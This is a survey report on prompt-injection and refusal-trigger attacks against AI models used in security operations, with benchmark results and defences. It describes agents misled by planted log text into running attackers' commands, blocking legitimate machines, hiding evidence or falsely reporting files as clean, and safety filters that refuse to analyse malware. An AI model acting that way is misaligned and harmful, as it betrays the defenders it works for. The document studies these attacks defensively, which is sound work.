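Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, published on 8 June 2026, describes a campaign against software developers. Socket, a company that looks for malicious code in packages, had by then counted 411 affected package versions in npm and 60 in PyPI. Some had names resembling those of popular packages, and others were malicious versions of real packages used in biological research. The malware steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers and from the automated systems that build software. The attackers can use a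 stolen publishing key to release more malicious packages.

Socket found a long comment at the top of the main malicious file, containing fake system instructions and text designed to trigger a model's safety policies. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says that text was about nuclear and biological weapons. A model that refused to process the comment might never examine the code below it, so the attackers didn't need to convince the model that the package was safe.

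Socket explained how the comment could cause a refusal or confuse a scanner that doesn't clearly separate a file's contents from its own instructions. Socket did not report testing the comment on any model.

An earlier attempt to stop a particular model came from the same family of malware. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), what appears to be the complete source code of Shai-Hulud was on GitHub on 12 May 2026, with a note inviting others to adapt it. SentinelLABS reports that the leaked code contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it.

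By the end of August, a Russia-aligned group had used text about nuclear weapons in an attack on a target in Ukraine, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026). ESET found the text in a script that downloads and installs further malware, and named the technique GuardBreaker. ESET did not report testing it on a model either, but the discovery suggests that the group, which ESET calls UAC-0099, expected its target to use an AI scanner.

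Attackers in one campaign may also have more than one aim. ESET notes that in the broader campaign Socket described, another company, StepSecurity, found an instruction to report the package as clean.

### How a safeguard comes to hide malware

AI providers train models to refuse help with weapons, and many also use separate filters to check a model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards work best when the person who supplies a forbidden request is also the person who wants the answer. In malware analysis, the attacker supplies the text and the defender wants the answer, so a refusal denies the defender a warning about the malware without harming the attacker.

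In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested whether this happens. He took a file that opened with text about weapons, from a recent wave of Shai-Hulud attacks, and gave it to several models through chatbots, through the programming interfaces that automated scanners use, through an agent, and on a local computer.

Safeguards blocked Claude's analysis in every set-up, including Claude Code. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but safeguards blocked the answer when Cohen used the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. A developer who had tested the file only in Gemini's chatbot would have had no warning that an automated scanner built on Gemini might fail.

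Cohen saw the blocked models begin to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a filter replaced their answers with refusals. Better resistance to planted instructions wouldn't solve this problem, because the filter reacts to the subject of the text regardless of whether the model follows its instructions. Reading the whole file at once wouldn't solve it either, because the filter then checks the weapons text together with the code.

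Cohen tested only how the models answered. His results show that the text can cause a refusal, but not that a scanner in actual use let the package through. He also warns that the results reflect each service's settings at the time and will change as providers adjust their filters.

Providers can't simply exempt files from these filters, because somebody could then get help with a weapon by putting the request in a file. The filters can also cause false refusals when no attacker has tried to trigger them. For example, Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from a breach.

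### Methods that don't depend on a model's reading

Socket states that conventional methods still work on the packages it found. An extra comment doesn't stop a signature rule from matching the rest of the file. Entropy checks measure how random the data looks, which can reveal encrypted or scrambled code. A parser, which works out the structure of source code, can separate comments from the code that will run. Behavioural rules examine what a program does, for instance in a sandbox (an isolated computer where analysts run suspicious files), and text that never runs has no direct effect on that behaviour.

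Several warning signs in Cohen's sample were detectable without a language model. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and contain nothing to run, yet it ran a script during installation. That script decoded and ran a large block of scrambled code. The package also depended on an additional program for running JavaScript, which it had no evident need for.

Sandboxing and source review can also miss malicious behaviour. Skynet looked for signs of a sandbox before continuing. Gaslight receives its settings from its operator when it runs, so running the file alone in a sandbox may reveal little of its normal behaviour. In some of the packages that Socket examined, the attackers had moved the first malicious step into a compiled component, where a reviewer who read only the Python source would not find it.

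Planted material can even affect conventional detection by accident. After Choi and colleagues added their false account to the Windows programs, Windows Defender no longer detected 10 of the 39 it had detected before. This happened because the additions changed file features that its rules relied on, such as sections and metadata, not because of what the account said.

Removing comments from a file before the model reads it would have kept the model from seeing the weapons text in Socket's packages. This wouldn't help with Skynet or Gaslight, which store the planted text as data inside a compiled program. As with logs, a company should keep the original file as evidence.

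Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect planted text because an attacker has to leave it readable for the model. This is convincing for direct orders and fake system messages. The false accounts in Choi and colleagues' study were also readable, but they resembled information found in legitimate software. To expose them, a scanner has to check their claims, for example by testing whether a program labeled as a well-known company's product has a valid digital signature from that company.

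### Why a missing verdict should count as suspicious

If a scanner records a model's refusal as "nothing found", a malicious file becomes a false negative even though the model never judged it harmless. Cohen recommends that developers treat a refusal as a missing result and send the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. ESET takes the same view of any missing output, and adds that no single model should have the authority to declare code safe.

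Ordinary software has little reason to include fake system failures or requests for help with weapons. A file that makes an analysis fail therefore deserves more suspicion than one a model can read normally, and a company should hold it until another method has examined it. But the failure alone doesn't prove the file is malicious, because an analysis can also fail when a service is down, when a file is too large, or when a filter mistakes code in a legitimate security tool for an attack.

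Sending every failure directly to a person would give attackers another opportunity. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human review and exploit the delay. For instance, an attacker could upload many harmless packages containing text about weapons to keep reviewers busy. Signature rules and a sandbox can examine such files first, leaving people more time for those that remain unclear.

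Cohen's results suggest that a second model may also be able to read a file that the first one refused. A model running on the company's own computers isn't subject to an outside provider's filter, but it may be easier to deceive with a false description. Even if it classifies the file as harmless, the company should wait for the other checks to finish before releasing the file.

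## When the model can act on what it reads

A model that only advises can mislead an analyst, but nothing changes in the organisation's systems until a person acts on the advice. If the model can run commands, block addresses or isolate computers, it can act on a wrong conclusion within seconds, using any permission the security team gave it.

An agent acts by writing a request that names a tool and its settings, such as the firewall and an address to block. Ordinary software then carries out the request under the agent's account. *PocketAgents* (2026), which proposes a library of defensive agents, points out that advice to block a suspicious machine must become a specific action, with a target and a scope, before it changes anything. A human analyst who fills in those details may notice that the address belongs to a supplier. When an agent fills them in, the firewall checks only whether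 the agent's account may add a rule, not whether the rule is justified.

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Addington's February 2026 workshop paper, *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a Microsoft update server for a hostile machine and blocks it, which stops security updates across the whole company. In another example, an agent correctly notices that someone is smuggling data out through domain name lookups and blocks the server that handles them. This stops the theft but also makes the network unusable. An attacker who can plant text in the agent's evidence can try to cause such a mistake.

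### Hiding, misleading and exploiting

Nakajima's tests of a forensic agent show three levels of harm. The agent controlled Velociraptor, a tool investigators use to collect data from many computers and run commands on them. The attacker planted text on the compromised Windows machine, in places such as its list of scheduled tasks. Nakajima first gave the agent administrator access to Velociraptor, then considered what would change under the tool's more limited investigator role.

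| Level of harm | What the agent did | Under the investigator role |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding evidence | Reported that it had found no threat | Still possible |
| Misdirecting the investigation | Called a legitimate browser-update task malicious and made up reasons | Still possible |
| Misusing the tool's powers | Ran the attacker's commands with Velociraptor's elevated privileges, and reached a second machine | Blocked |

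At the third level, the agent gave the attacker a way to get from the first machine to a Linux machine they had not compromised. The attacker controlled one computer before the investigation, but Velociraptor could run commands on every machine connected to it. Nakajima also describes how an agent could use one of Velociraptor's functions to send sensitive data to a server the attacker controls.

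The investigator role lets the agent collect the evidence it needs, but not run commands or use functions on the Velociraptor server. This removes the third level regardless of what the model concludes. The first two remain, because an agent needs no special permission to leave something out of a report or to report a harmless program as malicious. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON conference in August 2026, adds denial of analysis to the possible harms, and limited permissions wouldn't prevent that either.

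In Nakajima's trials, asking for fixed fields almost stopped the attack, but he measured only how often the agent hid evidence. He demonstrated the other two levels with Qwen3-235B but didn't measure how often they succeed.

Nakajima recommends fixed fields as a protection against harmful operations too, but his trials don't test this. An agent writes its report after using its tools, so a fixed report format doesn't by itself restrict the commands the agent runs.

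### How often models ran a planted command

LogJack, a benchmark that Shah published in April 2026, measures how often text planted in logs leads an agent to run a command. It tests agents that help engineers find and repair faults in cloud systems. Like security agents, they read logs and run commands. The benchmark has 42 items across five kinds of cloud log, including application logs, account activity records and software build output. Thirty-two items contain a planted command, and the other ten are harmless, though some describe completed repairs.

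Shah ran each item five times on eight models under three sets of standing instructions. In the active condition, the instructions allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. The passive condition added an instruction to only report findings and make no repairs. The encouraged condition included an instruction to apply any fix the model identified. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

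The table gives results for the active condition, except in the second column. A planted command counts only if the model's first dangerous command matched it word for word. The third column counts any dangerous command, such as one that changes access permissions or opens a connection to the attacker.

| Model | Planted command | Planted command, passive condition | Any dangerous command | Attack detected | Dangerous command on harmless logs |
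|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

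The word-for-word measure misses some successful attacks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but still issued the rest, which changed a setting in a live system. The broader measure in the third column can overcount successful attacks, because it includes dangerous commands that the model might have issued without the attack.

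Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with planted text and in 18% of trials with harmless logs, so the 15.6% may largely reflect a general readiness to make risky repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued them in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs, which makes it more likely that the planted text contributed. The comparison is only approximate because the harmless logs aren't the same logs with the attack removed.

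### Why the models differ

Shah argues that models differ in whether they treat text in a log as information or as instructions. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials without an attack, apparently because it tends to carry out whatever commands it reads. Devstral justified one planted change to access permissions by saying that the log documented the solution. An engineer might reason the same way, since real logs and error reports often suggest fixes.

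Recognising an attack also helps a model resist it, but not reliably. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials but obeyed a command disguised as a step in a company procedure in all five. Claude Opus detected more attacks than Claude Sonnet, but Opus sometimes issued the planted command and Sonnet never did.

Newer models may be more resistant, since the three models with the highest rates are also the oldest. But Shah tested only eight models from seven companies, so he can't separate the effect of age from differences in how each company trains its models. He also wrote all the attacks and used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous. The 86.2% is therefore Llama's result on one set of attacks, with tools that accept any command. An agent with fewer tools would do less damage.

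Instructing the models not to carry out repairs reduced the rate at which they issued the planted command to under 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30% of trials. A team therefore can't rely on such an instruction as a substitute for removing a permission. If Llama's account had been able only to read logs, the cloud service would have rejected any command to change something, whatever the model had concluded.

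The opposite instruction, to apply fixes directly, had mixed effects. Six of the items are designed to make the agent download or run the attacker's own code. When Shah gave GPT-4o this instruction, the attacks succeeded in 28 of 30 trials on these items, up from 22, but for Llama the number fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model ran such code under any instructions.

### Agents that contain too much or too little

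An agent that responds to intrusions needs more than read access. It may have to isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account, and a wrong choice can interrupt the organisation's work even if the agent has correctly identified the intruder.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models with these three powers in a simulated intrusion, each over 40 episodes. The attacker sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines, and tries to take data. The model has 15 steps to investigate and act, and some of the evidence contains planted instructions.

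| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless machines, domains or users. Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint. They looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions, depending on the model.

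Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longer than GPT-5.2 and made mistakes in fewer episodes, so Barnes describes it as better calibrated. But much of the difference in mistakes arises because Sonnet took no action in more than a third of episodes. It took a wrong action in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. All four models took roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Waiting therefore seems to have made Sonnet act less often without making its actions much more accurate.

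Planted instructions explain only part of these mistakes. Barnes counted an injection as successful when the agent acted on a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious overrides succeeded in 0% to 7% of episodes, while instructions that fitted the security setting succeeded in 15% to 25%. The standing instructions listed every containment tool and showed how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to act. Newer models have replaced all four.

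Agents can also do too little. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised computers. For each computer, the models received a copy of the disk and the related alerts, and were asked for a report and a repair plan. They reliably found problems that the alerts pointed to, but had difficulty finding intrusions that had raised no alert. No model produced a complete result for any computer. An incomplete response can leave the intruder inside after the organisation thinks the incident is over.

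Automatic action does have an advantage in speed. When Canale's simulated company acted automatically on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with six human reviews a day. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, but the median time was 28.7 minutes and staff had to do 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little else.

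### When planted text chooses what to block

An attacker may want the model to take a wrong action rather than no action. In a 2026 paper, Nguyen calls this actuator hijacking and demonstrates it on a deployed security system in which a model reads logs and changes firewall rules without human approval. The attacker has no access to the security operations center (SOC) and only needs to produce activity on a computer that the SOC monitors.

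Without defences, the attack led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, the defender's own system caused an outage by blocking the network's gateway, the device that connects it to other networks. The attacker might otherwise have needed much more access to cause that outage.

Nguyen's full defence reduced successful attacks to zero. Its main rule is that every detail of a privileged action must come from a trusted field that ordinary software has extracted from the record, so the model can't take an address from free text and pass it to the firewall. Eight scenarios with one model and one installation are too few to give a useful success rate, but they show that the whole path from a log entry to a firewall rule can work outside a purely simulated system.

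Blocking an address can be a mistake even when the model has extracted it correctly from the log, because an attacker may have forged the traffic to make it appear to come from an important internal machine. Addington guards against this with a list of essential machines that the agent can never isolate or shut down. Software outside the model enforces the list and treats unclassified machines as essential.

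Addington tested this with GPT-4, an older model, on 50 invented incidents. Fifteen contained either planted instructions or forged logs that implicated internal machines. The unprotected agent carried out a harmful action in 22% of those cases. Requiring it to submit each action in a strict format only reduced the rate to 18%, because a request to isolate the wrong machine can still be correctly formatted. With the full set of rules, the agent carried out no harmful actions, but the rules also blocked 6% of the correct actions in cases with real threats.

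These figures are hard to reconcile with another of Addington's results. When he switched off only the check on where evidence came from, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded. An agent that still had most of its protections should not have done much worse than one with none. The study supports the general idea of checking the target and the evidence separately from the model, but its percentages need independent confirmation.

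The list of essential machines also has a drawback. If an intruder really has taken over one of them, the agent can't isolate it, and the organisation has to wait for a person to do it. That is often the right choice for a machine everyone depends on, but the organisation still needs someone who can respond quickly.

### What least privilege leaves open

Least privilege means giving a tool only the permissions its task needs. It works well against commands the agent never has a legitimate reason to run. Shah notes that an agent limited to reading logs and describing cloud resources can't give an attacker new permissions or run the attacker's code, even if planted text completely misleads it.

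Attackers can still do serious harm through an agent that only has permission to read. OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, from April 2026, reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools during 2025 and stole passwords and cryptocurrency. All the compromised tools could read data, but none could change a firewall rule. A read-only agent therefore also needs limits on which data it can read and where it can send the results.

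Permissions are usually set for an account, although the need for them depends on the task. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) illustrates the problem with an agent on a shared research computer. A user who belongs to two projects asks the agent to find out why a job in the first project failed, and planted text in the log leads it to read the second project's files. The computer detects no violation because the user is allowed to open those files. The agent has still exceeded the authority implied by the request, but conventional access controls usually cannot represent that limit.

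A narrower arrangement gives the agent separate permissions for each task. *PocketAgents* attaches a manifest to each agent that lists what its reports may request, and the surrounding software decides whether to carry out each request. A team could also limit how many machines a response agent may isolate within an hour, or make its blocks expire unless an analyst renews them. These limits reduce the damage when the model's conclusion is wrong and make that damage easier to undo, but they don't make the conclusion more accurate.

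### Laboratory tests and real incidents

Nearly all the evidence about agents that carry out harmful actions comes from controlled tests. Shah intercepted the commands, Barnes and Canale used simulations, and Nakajima worked in an isolated environment. Nguyen ran a prepared set of attacks on a deployed system. Seymour tested planted text in a real company's log pipeline, but the poster's abstract gives no success rates.

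Tenet's demonstrations at DEF CON were closer to everyday use. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the attacks worked against agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, which many companies use to protect or monitor their systems. When a user asked an agent to review and fix errors, text planted in those errors led it to make harmful changes or run malware. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported attacks were laboratory tests, and that the agents' legitimate permissions made the effects worse.

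In April 2026, OODA Loop reported that agents able to change infrastructure had not yet been exploited at scale in real use. There has been at least one real attempt to turn an agent's powers against its users. Shah cites an attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in which someone inserted a prompt into the product's software telling the assistant to delete stored data, shut down cloud servers and remove user accounts. The attacker tampered with the tool itself, so this isn't an example of instructions planted in a log.

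The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring. Few organisations have long allowed agents to change firewalls or isolate machines, so attackers have had little to exploit. A hijacked agent may also be hard to recognise afterwards, since the system's records would show an authorised account taking a permitted action. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, investigators would need a record of what the agent had read before it acted.

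## Defences against injection and how well they hold

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do once planted text has misled it. Other defences are meant to keep the text from misleading the agent, or to stop a misled agent's output before it takes effect.

| Defence | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Labels outside text as untrusted data | A little extra text in every request |
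| Filtering | Removes or replaces suspicious text before the model reads it | May remove evidence |
| Detection model | Uses a second model to look for planted instructions | Extra computing and delay |
| Resistance training | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in evidence | Only whoever trains the model can do it |
| Fixed output | Allows only certain forms of answer | Loses detail that an analyst may need |
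| Separate reader and actor | Keeps tools away from the model that reads outside text | Less freedom to change plans during an investigation |
| Human approval | Makes a person confirm each action | Staff time and slower responses |

A defence's measured success depends heavily on how researchers test it. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker learns which attempts failed, changes the text and tries again. Several defences that performed almost perfectly in static tests have failed badly in adaptive ones.

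### Marking evidence as untrusted

Marking, which Pandey and Bhujang did by putting tags around each field, takes little effort and often helps. In 2024, Hines and colleagues cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% with a marking method called Spotlighting, as Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues report in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026).

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for testing agents, to test Spotlighting again, along with a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on the other method.

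Marking is fragile because the model processes the labels as text, like the rest of its input. An attacker who knows the labels can imitate them, a weakness Hines and colleagues pointed out themselves. Breitinger and colleagues recommend that the software around the model label every tool result automatically, instead of relying on a sentence in the standing instructions. This makes the marking consistent, but its effect still depends on how the model responds to it.

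### Filters and detection models

The simplest filters look for known phrases. David C advises developers to be wary of such filters, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Testing a filter only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a three-stage test of a sanitiser, a component that cleans text before an agent reads it. The researchers began with existing attacks and then tried versions that looked less like typical instructions. Finally, they had a language model revise each attack over ten rounds to defeat that particular sanitiser. The sanitiser looked nearly perfect in the first two stages, and only the third produced a notable number of successful attacks.

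Attackers can also get past a filter by splitting planted text across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time has little to recognise, but the model reads the entries together. When Karanjai and colleagues tested this attack, it succeeded in 76.4% of attempts. A filter could check the whole batch instead, but it would have to do so for every new search, because each search puts different entries next to each other.

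A detection model can recognise wording that isn't on a blocklist. But according to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a small detector can miss a disguised instruction that the larger main model can decode and follow, while a detector as capable as the main model slows down every request and uses more tokens. Red Hat compares detectors to firewalls that catch known attacks on an insecure website but don't repair the site.

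### Layered defences in LogInject

Since each of these methods misses some attacks, developers often combine them. Karanjai and colleagues tested such a combination with LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contain planted text. Each attack aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information, or take over the model's output. The 83.4% average attack success rate mentioned earlier comes from three models tested on this benchmark without defences, and the highest rate was 88.2%.

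The researchers then added an input filter, stricter standing instructions and a check on the model's output. Together these reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left an attack success rate of 8.4%. A 90.4% cut from the average of 83.4% would leave 8.0%, while the same cut from 88.2% would leave about 8.5%, so the 8.4% may be closer to a worst case.

A success rate of 8.4% is far better than 83.4%, but an outsider can send many requests at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds 8.4% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.916^10, or about 42%. At least one therefore succeeds in about 58% of cases.

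Real attempts aren't independent, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. An average of 8.4% might mean that 8.4% of the planted texts work every time and the others never do. An attacker who sent one of these texts ten times would still have an 8.4% chance of success, while one who sent ten different texts would have about a 58% chance. Alternatively, a few defenders' systems might be vulnerable to almost any planted text, while the rest resist nearly all of them. An attacker would then gain little by repeatedly targeting one well-protected organisation, but would eventually find a weak one by trying many.

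An attempt's chance of success also depends on earlier attempts, because an attacker can learn from failures and a defender who notices them can block the sender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack.

That works only if the attacker's failed attempts happen on the defender's system. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product has the same standing instructions for every customer, so an attacker who obtains a copy can practise on it. The same applies to a standard product used in a SOC. The attacker would then send the target only the version that worked.

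### False diagnoses that detectors missed

The filters and detectors described so far mostly look for text that tells a model what to do. At USENIX Security 2026, Pasquini and colleagues showed that these defences help little when the planted text gives a false explanation instead. They planted the false diagnoses described earlier, each with a harmful repair, for agents that handle faults in online services.

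The trials covered every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, with five runs of each. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of these 180 trials. Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old, so the percentage is a poor guide to current products. The attack also succeeded in 11 of 15 further trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert.

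Standard prompt injections did much worse. Pasquini and colleagues delivered ten of them in the same way, three times each, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of the trials. The agents could evidently recognise injected instructions, even though they accepted injected diagnoses.

The detectors had the same weakness. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted diagnosis, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic research, caught 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text, so a team that checked only for false alarms would have found nothing wrong.

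DataSentinel's result follows partly from its design. As Breitinger and colleagues explain, it inserts an instruction and checks whether the incoming text overrides it. A false statement contains no competing instruction, so the check has nothing to detect. A detector would need independent evidence about the fault to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong.

### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

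Pasquini and colleagues built a defence, AIOpsShield, that keeps all text written by outside users away from the agent, without trying to tell good text from bad.

Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends a unique, harmless marker through every public input it can find, then searches the logs and other monitoring data for it. An outsider could insert text wherever the marker appears. For each record containing the marker, a language model then writes a template that separates the outsider's text from the parts the system produced. An attacker can't interfere with this step because no real user's text is present yet.

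Once the agent is running, ordinary code applies the templates and replaces each outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can tell when two records refer to the same user. The original record stays in the log for human investigators.

AIOpsShield stopped all of the earlier attacks. This is stronger evidence than a zero success rate in a static test usually provides, because rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker if the agent never reads it. The attacker has to find a field that the templates don't cover. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage in this search because the defender can read the application's source code. They acknowledge that a template can be wrong, that some records may have no regular structure, and that AIOpsShield can't stop someone who tampers with the agent's tools.

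Removing the text barely reduced an agent's success rate in their test. With no attack under way, the agent attempted 12 fault-finding tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But the faults were wrongly configured network ports and a missing database user, and text typed by visitors would not have helped to find them. Pasquini and colleagues chose this defence because user-written text matters little in such work. They note that removing outside text would ruin an application meant to answer questions about that text.

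Security work is often closer to that second situation. An SQL injection attempt differs from an ordinary search mainly in what the visitor typed. If AIOpsShield replaced those words with a label, the model would learn that a request had caused an error, but not that it was an attempt to attack the database. Malware that smuggles out data through domain lookups puts the data in the domain names, which a label would also hide. Some attacks would remain visible, such as hundreds of failed logins for one username, which the model could still count because the label would be the same each time.

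Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against SOC tools as well, but they tested AIOpsShield only on repairing IT faults. A SOC could use ordinary code to describe the text hidden from the model, such as its length and any signature rule it matched. The model would then rely on existing rules to assess evidence it might otherwise have interpreted itself, so a new kind of attack that matched no rule could go unnoticed.

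### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model that has to read hostile text to resist it, by giving the model many injection attempts and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI automated the attacks by training an attacking model through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI used this model to make GPT-5.6 highly resistant to prompt injection. The attacking model had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

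Current models do very well against known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fell for less than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition in which people tried to break AI agents. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 also covers these attacks.

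Kurakin and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, then tested whether this resistance would hold against a capable attacker that adapts. They created 100 scenarios in which an agent used tools to complete a user's task while the attacker tried to make it call a specific, unrelated tool. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could see how close each attempt had come. The group had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt when the group ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

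| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model, yet the attackers eventually succeeded in a third of its scenarios. Weaker attackers almost never broke it within 150 attempts. An unchanged model can therefore become less resistant when a better attacking model becomes available. The results for Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek matter to SOCs that keep sensitive logs on their own computers, because organisations can run these open-weight models themselves.

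These tests gave attackers several advantages. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the additional defences that normally protect Gemini. The attackers received a score after every attempt, which an outsider writing to a log would not get. The unrelated tool calls were also harmless, so a model might have made them even if it would have refused obviously dangerous ones. In a separate test with Gemini's extra defences switched on, a group of attacking agents succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. That test used the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and a different attacking model, so it doesn't show how much the extra defences contributed.

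The results also illustrate how assuming that attempts are independent can mislead. If each attempt against Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, resistance of 87% after 150 attempts would imply about 74% after 320. The actual figure was 66%, perhaps because the attackers learned as they went. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since there were only 100 scenarios. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives almost exactly the observed 10%.

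### Restricting the output format

A fixed output format restricts the answers a model can give but doesn't control how it interprets its input. This explains why many attacks still succeeded against fixed formats in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, while almost none did in Nakajima's. Pandey and Bhujang's format still allowed the answers the attacker wanted. Nakajima's request was more detailed and also directed how the agent examined the evidence.

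Restricting the output works much better when ordinary software can recognise the harmful answer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences against more than 20,000 attacks, using an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each answer before the user received it.

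Software can search a model's answer for a known password, but it can't detect a wrong triage verdict that way. Most alerts are correctly labelled "benign", so blocking the word would make the tool useless, and the check has to cover the reasons for the verdict instead. Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring the model to name the log fields that support any benign verdict, and allowing it to recommend no action only if software can verify that evidence. The software could then reject a verdict that rests entirely on a field the attacker could write. This would send more harmless alerts to analysts, because innocent explanations also appear in such fields.

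### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

An organisation can also design the system so that even a model misled by planted text can't choose an action. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses such designs. A planner decides on the steps before any model reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads that text and answers the questions set out in the plan. A monitor checks each tool request and can compare its details with a list of allowed values. Some monitors also withdraw certain tools once an agent has read untrusted text.

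Separation protects the system's actions much better than the quarantined model's verdicts. In a SOC, for example, the plan might be to ask the quarantined model whether a web request was an attack and, if so, to open a case with the source address from the log's address field. Text planted in the request could make the model answer "no", so that an attack goes unreported. It couldn't make the system block a different address, because the plan has no blocking step and takes the address from a field that the planted text can't change.

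*PlanGuard* (2026) reports an attack success rate of zero for a related design, in which an isolated planner works out what the user's request requires and later checks compare the agent's actions with that plan. The design also blocked very few legitimate actions. But the test used InjecAgent, a benchmark of fixed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues say that leading models have resisted such benchmarks since late 2025, so the result is only weak evidence that the design would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

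Harmful requests can also satisfy the monitor's rules. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* gives the example of an agent that pays bills. A list of approved payees stops it from sending money to an attacker, but not from paying an approved company twice. In another example, planted text makes a coding agent change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have refused. Similarly, if planted text told a SOC's agent to isolate a harmless computer, the monitor would not stop it if its rules allowed the agent to isolate that computer.

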